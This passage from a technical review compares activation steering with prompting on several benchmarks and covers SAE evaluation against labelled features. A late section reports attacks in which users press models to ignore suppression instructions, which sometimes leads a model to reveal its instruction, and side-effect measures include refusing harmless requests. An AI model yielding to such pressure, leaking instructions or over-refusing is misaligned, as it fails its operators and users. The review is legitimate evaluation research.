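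*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations token by token with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a standard steering vector shifts them equally at every token. The paper's A-PSR method therefore learns a direction at each layer and a small function that sets the strength for each token, both trained to reproduce the prompted activations.

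A method that imitates prompting outscored it, so AxBench's prompting score was never an upper limit. The gain comes from the concept score, and on the 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction, so much of the advantage may come from pushing the concept harder than the original prompt did. On a different test of formatting instructions that a program can check, A-PSR reached at most 71.9% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of those instructions ask, for example, for a specific number of sections, which a single learned direction cannot represent.

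FLAS has the strongest evidence of beating prompting on new concepts. The method, introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), trains a network that takes a concept's description as input and moves each activation in three small steps, recalculating the direction each time. It beat prompting by 0.253 on the 2B model without tuning for each concept.

FLAS leads prompting by only 0.022 on the 9B model. Jin and colleagues give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.05 for their 2B score, so if the 9B score is about as uncertain, this lead is too small to show that FLAS is better. FLAS also trained on about 16,000 concepts, all from the same kind of SAE label list as the test concepts. On the 2B model, it still scored below prompting when trained on 1,900 concepts and overtook it somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. The prompting score comes from earlier papers, and prompting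 received no comparable effort. A fairer comparison would be with a prompt-writing model tuned on the same examples.

The vector applied to four prompt tokens had mixed results against prompting. With paired training, Bao and colleagues' vector scored 0.803 on the 2B model at layer 10, compared with 0.698 for prompting. On the 9B model, it scored lower than prompting, at 0.905 to 1.075. On Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, it scored higher, at 1.102 to 1.060.

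The order on Qwen reversed when they added concepts to answers to arithmetic problems, with prompts of around 1,000 tokens. Prompting scored 1.47 and the vector 1.08. The model solved 97% of the problems with neither method, 93.4% with prompting and 79.2% with the vector. AxBench does not count this kind of loss in accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that no activation steering method they tested expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

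### Choosing and labelling SAE features again

The published feature labels may have held SAEs back in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced them with tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, public question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking, law and physics.

Their procedure treats each SAE feature as a detector. A feature predicts a tag for a post if it is active on more than a threshold fraction of the post's tokens. They compare these predictions with the real tags using a version of the F1 score that corrects for some tags being much rarer than others. F1 is high when a detector finds most of the right posts and few wrong ones. They discard tags with too few posts and features that seem to have little influence on the model's output, then keep the 50 best matches.

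They steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32. For each feature, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions and used cross-validation, choosing the strength on some of the instructions and scoring it on the rest. They say AxBench instead used one strength for all features, but Jin and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both describe AxBench as choosing a strength for each concept. If those descriptions are right, the change in tuning is smaller than it appears, and more of the improvement must come from the features and labels.

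For several forums, the SAEs' average score came close to AxBench's LoRA score. But Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and did not train LoRA on the new labels, so they compared SAEs on Stack Exchange tags with LoRA on Neuronpedia labels.

The difference in labels matters because the new ones are easier. A tag may be as simple as "baseball", while one AxBench label reads "specific names and geographical locations, particularly related to legal cases or contexts". When the researchers reran prompting on the tags, its score also rose clearly, which they suggest is because the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA would probably have improved for the same reason. The "on par with LoRA" result therefore compares scores on different labels, and LoRA's score was low to begin with. AxBench's LoRA scored 0.602 at layer 20, while the RePS vector scored 0.892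 at the same layer of the same model.

Selection also limits what the result means for a developer, because this procedure keeps only the features that match some tag especially well, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the published feature labels. The result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but a developer with a particular concept in mind needs one of those features to match it. Relabelling doesn't fully explain the result, because the selected features steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels.

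There is good evidence that the improvement is not just overfitting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the procedure on seven forums at layer 32, and it also worked when they tested it on four other forums and on layer 17. It did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with a different set of SAEs.

### Whether prompting is an unfair reference

Instruction training, the basis of Jørgensen and Hansen's objection to using prompting as a reference, also helps the other methods. Two of AxBench's three scores reward a fluent answer to the user's request, and a steered model relies on its instruction training to give one. LoRA and the steering vectors also learned from answers that a prompted model wrote. Several methods now score higher than AxBench's prompts on at least some models, so prompting's advantage was not too large to overcome.

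Jørgensen and Hansen themselves say prompting's superiority is important for most practical applications. They describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production. Developers can also combine prompting and steering. In the formatting test, Heyman and Vandeputte raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 85.7% with a prompt alone to 93.1% by adding a steering method. If a method is meant to supplement a prompt, the prompt-only score of 85.7% is the floor, and the useful comparison is with a better prompt.

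When the aim is instead to find out whether a feature's label is correct, prompting can score well for reasons unrelated to the feature, as it did when the labels became simpler. The overall score can also be low even when the label is correct. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature labelled "China" and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. This was strong evidence that the label was right, but the answer's overall score was zero because it got full marks for the concept and zero for following the instruction.

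When only the concept score is counted, the new labels closed most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting. Prompting is still a useful reference there because it shows how high the judge's score goes when the model is asked directly to express the label. But testing whether a label fits its feature requires a different reference, such as the concept score when a randomly chosen feature is amplified instead.

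## SteerScope and RealControlBench: counting what steering damages

A steered model could get a high overall score on AxBench even if steering had made it worse at arithmetic. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reran the AxBench methods as part of SteerScope, a larger evaluation that also tests for side effects. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Of its 15 measures, one is AxBench's concept score, eleven cover side effects, and three test how well the steering effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

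### How SteerScope adds up side effects

Two of the eleven side effects are the judge's scores for fluency and relevance to the instruction. Four come from standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (only its easiest problems) and IFEval (formatting instructions that a program can check). TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and BBQ gives two scores for social bias. The last two, from JailbreakBench, are how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

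For each measure, Yang and colleagues compare the steered model with the untouched one and divide by the width of the scale:

degradation = (untouched score − steered score) / scale width

They reverse the subtraction where a lower score is better. The scale width is 2 for the judge's marks and 1 for everything else. The composite side effect is the unweighted average of the eleven degradations.

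Suppose steering lowers the average fluency score from 1.9 to 1.7 and MMLU accuracy from 57% to 52%, but also lowers the refusal rate on harmless requests from 10% to 6%. The degradations are 0.10, 0.05 and −0.04. If the other eight measures don't change, the composite is 0.11 / 11 = 0.01.

Because of the negative term, an improvement on one measure can cancel a loss on another. This probably happens in practice, because methods' rankings on refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or even negatively with their rankings on most other measures. The composite also can't show damage to an ability that the model barely had. A model that solves 5% of the mathematics problems can lose at most five points, and Yang and colleagues suspect that low starting scores hide some of the damage on the 2B model.

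### A curve in place of a single point

A steering method's effect and damage both depend on its strength, so Yang and colleagues ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plotted the composite side effect against the concept mark. Each adjustable method appears as a curve, while prompting and fine-tuning appear as single points. An adjustable method clearly beats prompting if, at some strength, it has both a higher concept mark and less damage.

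No activation steering method did this on either model. A-PSR, the method that outscored prompting on AxBench, raised the concept mark by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model at the strengths that gave its best overall scores. At those strengths, its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, equivalent to losing 11 or 12 points out of 100 on every measure.

This is weaker than saying that prompting is the best method, since a developer who needs the concept to appear very strongly might accept A-PSR's extra damage. But the comparison favored steering, because each steering method needed to do well at only one strength to beat the single prompt that was tried.

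The result could also depend on weighting the eleven side effects equally, when someone building a mathematics tutor would care more about MATH than about BBQ. To test this, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each set whether any other method, at any strength, beat prompting on both effect and damage. When all sets of weights were equally likely, another method beat prompting in 0.17% of draws on the 2B model and 0.08% on the 9B model. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures rose to about 11% and 8%.

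So the finding holds for almost anyone who cares about a broad mix of side effects, but is less secure for someone who cares about only one or two. Randomizing the weights doesn't account for side effects that SteerScope leaves out, such as the loss of accuracy with long prompts that Bao and colleagues found. This method also treats the measured scores as exact, so it doesn't show how often chance variation in the tests would change the result.

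On the 2B model, a few methods raised MMLU accuracy slightly at low strength. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the concept and was not a general benefit of disturbing the model a little. Reporting only low-strength results could make such a method appear free of side effects, although it would also have little effect on the concept at that strength.

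One possible reason damage grows with strength is that steering disturbs attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering applied to queries, the internal vectors that help set these attention weights. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the weight. Steering often moved weight away from these tokens, and did so more as strength increased.

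When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the vector most likely to change attention, the model kept its other abilities but lost most of the steering effect. Removing only the parts that moved attention weight away from the important tokens cut the damage to between a seventh and a fifth of its original level and kept over 95% of the effect. The 95% figure takes ordinary steering as the ceiling, so it doesn't show whether the repaired method would match a prompt. Most methods in SteerScope change activations more broadly than this one, and attention may explain less of their damage.

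### A-PSR learns from the prompt it competes with

At every layer, the A-PSR method of Heyman and Vandeputte changes each activation h to:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

Here z is the direction of the push, and w and b determine how hard to push at each token. Heyman and Vandeputte train all three jointly across all layers to match, as closely as possible, the activations that the steering prompt produces on the same question and answer.

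The prompt is therefore both what A-PSR learns to imitate and its performance ceiling. In SteerScope, A-PSR learned from the same prompts that Yang and colleagues used as the prompting reference. A perfect copy would perform exactly as well as the prompt, so any improvement over the prompt must come from something other than imitation.

One source is the strength α, which developers can raise after training. A strength of 1 roughly matches the prompt's effect. In SteerScope, A-PSR's best overall scores came at strengths of 2 on the 2B model and 2.5 on the 9B model, so the version that beat the prompt exaggerated the prompt's effect. Another source is the training text. On AxBench, A-PSR learned from answers written by a stronger model, and in a separate test of personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte discarded answers in which the prompt had failed, leaving only its successes for training.

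The table compares A-PSR with two kinds of prompt in SteerScope's English test, which used 50 concepts. Each figure is the change from the untouched model's score on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Prompt written by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| 2B | Fixed template | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.601 |
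| 2B | A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
| 9B | Prompt written by a language model | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| 9B | Fixed template | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 | 0.985 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |

On the 2B model, A-PSR lost more than four times as much relevance as the written prompt but still scored higher overall. This can happen because AxBench's formula lowers the score far more for a missing concept than for a partly irrelevant answer. If a prompted model gives five perfect answers and five good ones that omit the concept, it averages 1.0. A steered model that includes the concept every time but gets 1 for relevance averages 1.5.

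For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte also searched for the strength at which A-PSR's answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly both showed the trait. A-PSR scored 92.5 to the prompt's 91.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, 96.4 to 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and 83.9 to 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two leads are too small to mean much, but the third is substantial. Matching coherence this way is as informative as a full curve if coherence is the only side effect that matters. SteerScope's less favourable result for A-PSR may come partly from counting ten other side effects.

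### Less training data and other languages

A-PSR's lead over prompting on the overall score also depends on how much training data it gets. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, it gained less than the written prompt on both the 2B model (0.628 versus 0.785) and the 9B model (0.914 versus 1.062). The prompt needs no examples, so the smaller set is the more realistic comparison for a developer with only a few.

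FLAS beat prompting in Jin and colleagues' own tests but did worse than prompting in SteerScope's English test, even with all the examples. It gained 0.615 overall on the 2B model and 0.854 on the 9B model, compared with 0.844 and 1.028 for the written prompt. Yang and colleagues appear to have trained FLAS on only 500 concepts, far fewer than Jin and colleagues used, which probably explains the lower scores. These scores are a fair measure of what FLAS can do with 500 concepts, but they would be a poor ceiling for a new method of the same kind.

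SteerScope also reports the share of a method's English gain that remains when the instructions are in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. Like the recovered share, this figure is unreliable when its denominator, here the English gain, is small. On the 9B model, the linear probe ranked first at 123%, and the written prompt scored 95%. But the probe gained only 0.21 in English and 0.26 in the other languages, while the prompt gained 1.03 and 0.98.

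### How much the prompt itself matters

The fixed template in the table is an instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the 2B model, it had less effect than the written prompt and did more damage. On the 9B model, it had the largest concept gain of any method tested, 1.453, but lost much more relevance. A steering method with a concept gain of 1.2 on the 9B model would therefore have a stronger effect than prompting if the reference is the written prompt, but a weaker one if it is the template.

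SteerScope's main finding holds only against the written prompt. Compared with the template on the 9B model, A-PSR had almost the same concept gain and lost less than half as much relevance, though it lost more fluency. This is the best result for steering in the table, but it might not hold against a better forceful prompt, because the template is a single untuned sentence.

A developer could also plot a curve for prompts by asking for the concept once, in every paragraph, or in every sentence, and measuring the effect and damage of each version. SteerScope has only two points on such a curve. Steering gets credit for being adjustable, and testing a set of increasingly forceful prompts would show how much more adjustable it is than prompting.

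Prompts meant to do the same thing can produce different activations. Heyman and Vandeputte compared A-PSR's activations in Llama-3.2-3B with those produced by several sycophancy prompts. From layer 10 onwards, A-PSR's activations were closer to those of the prompt it imitated than the other prompts' activations were.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how much such differences affect the score. They defined 20 behaviours, had a language model write five prompts for each, and tested every prompt on 100 questions with Gemma 3 27B. The score is the average of a concept mark and a coherence mark, each out of 100.

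| Behaviour | Mean of five prompts | Best of five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Apathetic | 63.68 | 76.36 |
| Self-deprecating | 68.44 | 78.72 |
| Sycophantic | 77.61 | 83.92 |
| Humorous | 83.89 | 86.03 |
| Google-centric | 92.22 | 92.60 |

Across all 20 behaviours, the best prompt beat the mean by an average of 3.3 points. The choice between them as the reference hardly matters for most behaviours, but a steering vector that scored 70 for apathy would be six points above the mean and six below the best prompt.

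Robertson and colleagues use the mean score of their five prompts as the prompting baseline because they build their steering vectors from all five. That baseline is sensible for testing whether a vector preserves the prompts' effect. But a developer choosing between a vector and a prompt would use the best prompt available, so the best prompt's score is closer to the right ceiling. That score is somewhat too high because Robertson and colleagues chose the best prompt using the same questions they scored it on. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another would remove this bias.

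Their steering scores have the same bias, and it is probably larger. For each vector, they tried 50 combinations of layer and strength and kept the best score on the evaluation questions. Comparing this best-of-50 score with the mean of five prompts would favor steering, although Robertson and colleagues present the mean only as a guide.

### What happens on the next turn

A method can also win on one score and lose on a fuller one when it is tested on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *RealControlBench*, which Cai, Hu and colleagues released in October 2026, compares prompting with several kinds of steering on three models. In one test, the model gets a request and a list of tools. It should call a tool if it has everything it needs, ask a question if information is missing, or explain that it can't help if no tool fits.

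Cai and colleagues scored 600 of these first decisions. In the 400 cases where the model should not yet call a tool, they then supplied the missing information or tool and checked whether the model made the correct tool call. The follow-up counts as a success only if the first decision was also right. In the table, PCA means steering along the first principal component, a method AxBench also tested.

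| Model | Method | First decision | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No steering | 32.00% | 13.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompting | 40.50% | 24.50% |
| Qwen3-8B | PCA | 42.00% | 16.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 25.67% | 2.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 41.00% | 20.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PCA | 29.17% | 4.00% |
| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | 38.67% | 20.50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 65.67% | 45.25% |
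| Gemma-2-9B | PCA | 44.17% | 25.75% |

On Qwen3-8B, PCA scored higher than prompting on the first decision, 42.00% against 40.50%, but much lower on the follow-up, 16.25% against 24.50%. With prompting as the ceiling, PCA's recovered share was 118% on the first decision and 28% on the follow-up. The lead on the first decision is 9 decisions out of 600 and could easily be chance, especially since Cai and colleagues tried 15 combinations of layer and steering strength. The deficit on the follow-up is 33 cases out of 400, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

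A likely explanation is that the steering stays on. A vector that makes the model more likely to ask a question still does so after the user has answered, whereas a prompted model can detect from the conversation that the instruction no longer applies. A test that ended after the first turn would have missed this difference.

In longer conversations, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, but the success rates were so low that the comparison means little. Unmodified Gemma completed 3 of 600 conversations, compared with 6 with prompting and 7 with the best steering methods. The recovered share is therefore 133%, and it exceeds 100% because of one conversation.

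Another RealControlBench test asks for a simple format, such as lowercase text or a one-sentence answer. The prompted model gets the instruction with the user's question, while the steered model gets only the question and a vector that has to replace the instruction. Cai and colleagues computed each vector from the difference between the activations on 100 questions with and without the instruction.

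Prompting succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, while the best steering method succeeded 28% to 39% of the time. When the answer had to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every steering method scored zero. Steering did this much worse even though Cai and colleagues chose its layers and strengths on the same questions they used for the final score, and did not tune the prompt.

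For a developer who can write the instruction, this is a fair comparison and prompting is the obvious choice. Cai and colleagues also want to know whether a vector can reproduce an instruction's effect on new questions. For that purpose, the prompt is closer to an oracle, because it gives the model the exact wording. Comparing the vectors with the untouched model, which scored 0.5% to 3.2%, is more informative and shows that they reproduced part of the instruction's effect.

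### When prompting falls below the floor

Prompting is a much weaker reference when the goal is hard to put into an instruction, such as solving more mathematics problems. In Cai and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, the untouched model solved 228 of 280 problems, the prompted model 222 and the best steering method 236. With prompting as the ceiling, the recovered share is −133%, although the steered model had the highest score. All these differences are small enough to be chance, but a prompt that doesn't improve on the untouched model can't serve as a ceiling.

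A similar problem arose when Cai and colleagues asked models to label an agent's next action as safe or unsafe. On Qwen3-8B, the best steering method was right 48.26% of the time and prompting was right 46.88% of the time. Steering beat prompting, but both scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Shorter reasoning is easier to request in a prompt, and prompting was again a strong reference. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting reduced reasoning length by 29.6% and accuracy by 3.4 points. The steering method that shortened reasoning most reduced length by 22.8% and accuracy by 16.8 points. On Qwen3-8B, prompting reduced length by 41.5% and accuracy by 3.6 points, while no steering method reduced length by more than 3.2%.

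For the mathematics test, a better reference would use the same information as the steering vectors. Cai and colleagues built those vectors from 160 problems by contrasting correct solutions from GPT-5.1 with the model's own attempts. RealControlBench includes neither a LoRA trained on the 160 solutions nor a prompt with a few of them as worked examples, though either would show how much a simpler method could gain from the same data.

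## A small grammar task: features built from human labels as the reference

When SAE steering loses to a prompt, as it did in AxBench, the scores don't show whether the SAE learned poor features or whether no set of features could have done better. Eight months before AxBench came out, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used labelled sentences to build an oracle set of features, and checked that it worked before using it as a ceiling for SAEs.

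### How labels become features

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, gets about 91% of such sentences right. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this to 26 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

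Makelov and colleagues describe each sentence by three attributes: the single name (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of the two comes first. The feature for "single name = Mary" is a difference between two averages:

u(single name = Mary) = average activation when the single name is Mary − average activation over all sentences

They compute one such vector for every value of every attribute, at each place in the model that matters for the task. Together the vectors for one place form a feature dictionary. With 216 names and two possible orders, it has 434 entries, but any one sentence uses only three:

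activation ≈ overall average + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

To change Mary to Mike, the researchers subtract Mary's feature and add Mike's. As with AxBench's difference-in-means vectors, Mary's feature would contain part of John's if the two names usually appeared together. They avoid this by varying the three attributes independently. Where that isn't possible, they recommend fitting all the features together by least-squares regression.

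### Testing the oracle first

In the first test, Makelov and colleagues replace the real activations in a group of heads with the three-feature approximations and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. Normally the model gives the right name about 27 times the probability of the wrong one. They also run the test in reverse, removing the approximation and keeping only what it missed. If that remainder is useless, the model should do as badly as when it gets only the overall average. The labelled features do well in both directions.

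In the second test, editing, the researchers swap one feature for another. They compare the model's next word with the word it produces when they instead insert the complete activation from the target sentence (the same sentence with Mike in place of Mary). The two words agreed more than 80% of the time for the single name and the order. For the repeated name, they mostly agreed even without an edit, so the floor was too close to the ceiling for this part of the test to show much.

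The third test checks whether features mean what they seem to mean. For each feature, Makelov and colleagues look for a simple description, such as "the single name is Mary", that matches the sentences on which the feature is active, and they score the match with F1. They then remove the features that have no good description and see whether the model can still do the task. The labelled features get a perfect F1 by construction, which isn't evidence in their favour, so the researchers add a harder check that splits the heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Most pairs contribute almost nothing, and those that matter are mainly the ones Wang's account predicts.

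The oracle could have failed these checks. When the researchers instead labelled each sentence by its first, second and third name, which seems just as natural, the approximations were poor. An SAE measured against the resulting dictionary might have looked better than it was, as the RePS vector did when compared with an untuned LoReFT.

### A higher reference inside the editing test

The editing test has two ceilings, the labelled dictionary and complete replacement of the activation. Complete replacement scores 100% by definition because its result is the answer that every other edit has to match. An SAE therefore recovers a smaller share of the effect of complete replacement than of the labelled dictionary's effect.

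Complete replacement is a good definition of success because it shows what the model would have done at that point, even if that isn't the right answer to the sentence. Changing the order attribute in some heads makes the model more likely to repeat John, and a good edit has to reproduce that effect. But complete replacement is a poor method to compare an SAE with, because it would score 100% even if the three attributes were so entangled that nobody could change one without the others. The labelled dictionary shows that separate edits are possible, and roughly how well they can work.

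An SAE edit can also succeed by overwriting nearly everything, so Makelov and colleagues measure how much of the SAE's reconstruction each edit removes and compare this with how much the labelled edit removes. Counting the features an edit changes isn't enough. In an extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for each combination of names and order, about 93,000 in all. It could make any edit by swapping one feature for another, but each swap would replace the whole description of the sentence.

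### How far the SAEs fell short

The researchers trained one group of SAEs on sentences from the task and another on ordinary web text. Most of the task-trained SAEs preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right name, measured from a floor set by the average activation. They used up to 25 active features, while the oracle needed three. The researchers could edit the order and, to a small extent, the single name by changing two to six features.

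The web-trained SAEs did much worse. They often needed changes to 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes even 32 weren't enough. Many of these edits removed almost the whole reconstruction. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task sentences with feature directions fixed at random values. These random-direction SAEs supported edits about as well as the web-trained SAEs did, and much worse than the ordinary task-trained ones.

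The oracle also helped explain some of the failures. One attention head carries both names, yet SAEs trained on it found features for up to 85% of the single names and at most 10% of the repeated ones, across a wide search of training settings. The labelled features for repeated names were slightly shorter vectors. As the researchers subtracted more of the single-name features from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. An SAE seems to learn the larger signal at the expense of the smaller, even when the model uses both.

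### The gap shrank when the SAEs got more care

The May 2024 paper concluded that SAEs fell short of the labelled features. A month later, the same researchers wrote in *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) that their way of choosing SAEs had been "unfair to SAEs". They had chosen the SAEs by general training measures, without checking which ones worked well for editing.

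For the follow-up, Makelov improved the training and compared 56 candidates at each place in the model, from four penalty settings and 14 points in training. He kept the candidate whose edits came closest to the target activations. He also tried gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. When an edit changed only two features, as a labelled edit does, gated SAEs came close to the oracle's accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, though they removed more of the activation. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, reported similar results. In the ICLR version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) changed the paper's conclusion to say that newer SAEs are "competitive with supervised features", though plain SAEs remained markedly worse.

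Here the reference stayed the same, and the conclusion changed because the tested method had been badly tuned. AxBench had the opposite problem with LoRA. Checking the oracle guards against a ceiling that is too low, but not against poor tuning of the tested method.

The new selection rule uses the target sentences, so the human labels helped to choose the SAEs. This could have inflated the scores, but top-k SAEs provide some evidence against that. They keep only the k most active features. With k set to 3 and no choice among training checkpoints, they beat gated SAEs in most comparisons. However, the 3 came from the oracle, so someone without the labels would not have known to choose it.

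The improvement also applies only to SAEs trained on the task itself. The 2025 paper includes no gated or top-k SAEs trained on web text for the grammar task. The nearest evidence comes from a small model trained on children's stories and tested on sentences about a child who loves both an animal and a sport. Complete replacement made the new animal rank first among six in 77.1% of cases, compared with 73% for the labelled feature. Top-k SAEs trained on the general story collection had less effect than the labelled feature, even with eight features changed. Developers mostly use SAEs trained on general text, so the original finding of a shortfall may still be the better guide for them.

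### What if the model divides the task differently?

The main objection, which Makelov and colleagues raise themselves, is that people chose the three attributes. An SAE might divide the same information in another way that works equally well, and score lower only because its features don't match the labels.

For example, an SAE might have no feature for Mary, but one for "Mary or Anna" and another for "Mary or Tom". Both are active only when the name is Mary, so together they identify her. Each is active whenever the name is Mary, but if the names are equally common, half of its activations are for the other name. Its F1 for Mary is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67, below the 0.8 that the researchers usually require. The SAEs they trained resembled this scheme of overlapping groups more than any other they considered, so the objection applies to real SAEs.

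Their answer is an editing test that doesn't depend on what the features mean. A search program edits the original activation to bring it as close as possible to a target activation. It can remove features that are active in the original and add features that are active in the target, up to a fixed number of changes. Finding the best combination would take too long, so the program picks features greedily, one at a time. Because it may miss a better set, the SAE's score is a lower bound on what its features could do.

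The follow-up provides good evidence that ignoring meaning was the right choice. Gated SAEs edited better than plain ones, even though their features were somewhat less similar to the labelled features. Scoring SAEs by their resemblance to the oracle would have ranked the two kinds in the wrong order.

This is only a partial answer, because the labels still determine which edits count. Each target sentence changes one of the three chosen attributes, and the labelled dictionary also sets the number of permitted changes. With the overlapping groups, changing one name usually means removing two features and adding two, so a limit of two changes would penalise that scheme again. This may not matter much in practice, since allowing more changes helped plain SAEs only slightly. The test of whether the approximated activations suffice for the task avoids the problem, because it doesn't use the attributes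 to judge an SAE.

The search also gives the SAE an advantage that a developer wouldn't have, because it uses the target activation. Anyone who had that activation could simply insert it. A labelled edit needs only the old name and the new one. Makelov and colleagues therefore ran a second version that chose features by how well their descriptions matched the two names. This is closer to how someone would use an SAE, and in the follow-up the edits worked noticeably less well.

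### Extending the idea beyond templates

Later papers also test features against known concepts. *SAGE* (2024) uses the regression form of the labelled dictionary to evaluate larger SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) tests more than 200 SAEs on four broad abilities, one of which is separating concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) measures separately whether a concept can be recovered from the features and whether it is split across several of them. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) checks whether SAE features can change one human-chosen attribute, such as a continent or a gender, without disturbing others.

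*AlignSAE* (2025) adds a training stage that uses concept labels to tie concepts to particular SAE features, because its ordinary SAE spread each concept over hundreds to thousands of features. A labelled dictionary would be a fairer comparison for such an SAE than for an ordinary one, since both would have learned from labels.

Applying the full approach to open-ended behaviour is much harder. Makelov and colleagues chose which attributes to try from an existing account of how the model does the grammar task. They could also write pairs of sentences that differ in exactly one attribute, and the result of an edit was a single word. Nobody has a comparable list of attributes for honest advice, and it is difficult to write two conversations that differ only in honesty. Even with such a pair, many answers would be acceptable, so agreement on the next word would not measure success.

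Makelov and colleagues reduced the work in their two extra tasks by studying only a few attributes in a few places. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17". Swapping two SAE features matched complete replacement 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit. They acknowledge that these tasks are still artificial. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation* covers free text, though again with small models trained on children's stories. For truly open-ended tasks, Makelov and colleagues suggest starting with methods that generate many concept vectors. Those vectors would need to pass the same kinds of checks as the grammar features before their score could serve as a ceiling.

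## Refusing and withholding: references for methods that hold a model back

AxBench tests methods for adding a concept to a model's answers. Safety work more often requires the model to leave out a subject or decline a request. Prompting is a strong reference for adding concepts but less dependable for holding a model back, because some users want the model to ignore its instructions.

### Suppressing a concept

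Wu, Yu and colleagues, whose paired training improved steering vectors on AxBench, also tested those vectors with negative strength, which pushes the model away from a concept. They kept AxBench's formula but replaced the concept score c with 2 − c, so a fluent, relevant answer with no trace of the concept scores the full 2. For the prompting reference, they had GPT-4o-mini write an instruction to avoid the concept.

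The researchers tested suppression with two kinds of user. Ordinary users sent requests that a language model had rewritten to draw out the concept. The others pressed the model to ignore its instructions, and for these users the researchers tried putting the prompt both before and after the user's request.

| Model | Users | Prompt placed first | Prompt placed last | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
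| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 1.297 | – | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Pressing | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ordinary | 1.258 | – | 1.031 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Pressing | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

On the 27B model, the vector reached 82% of the prompt's score with ordinary users and 267% with users who pressed.

The prompt's fall from 1.258 to 0.275 can't be attributed to pressure alone, because the two tests use different concepts. The test with ordinary users used topics from AxBench, and a language model judged the results. The test under pressure used 20 rules such as "include a telephone number", and a program checked the results. These rules may be harder to suppress even when the user cooperates. Testing them with ordinary users would show how much of the fall they explain. The comparison between prompt and vector under pressure doesn't have this problem, since both were tested with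 the same rules and users.

That comparison also favours the vector because the users were attacking a written instruction, which a vector doesn't have. The vector withstood those attacks, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding attacks adapted to it.

The vector's lead also depends on the layer. On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the vectors are more robust only at the earlier of the two layers tested, although Wu, Yu and colleagues describe them as more robust on all four models. At the later layer, the vectors scored 0.557 and 0.518, below the prompt placed first.

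The better position for the prompt varies. Under a different attack on the 12B model, the prompt placed last did about as well as the vector, while the prompt placed first did much worse. But placing it last made the model more likely to reveal the instruction.

When users pressured the model to drop its instructions, the prompt scored lower on the 27B model than on the 12B model. Wu, Yu and colleagues think this is because a model that follows instructions better also follows the user's instruction to ignore the earlier ones. If so, the ability that made prompting harder to beat on larger models in AxBench makes it easier to beat here.

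### Why refusing everything gets a perfect score

For refusal, researchers mostly use one of three references: refusal of every harmful request, the same model with a safety prompt, or a version of the model already trained to refuse.

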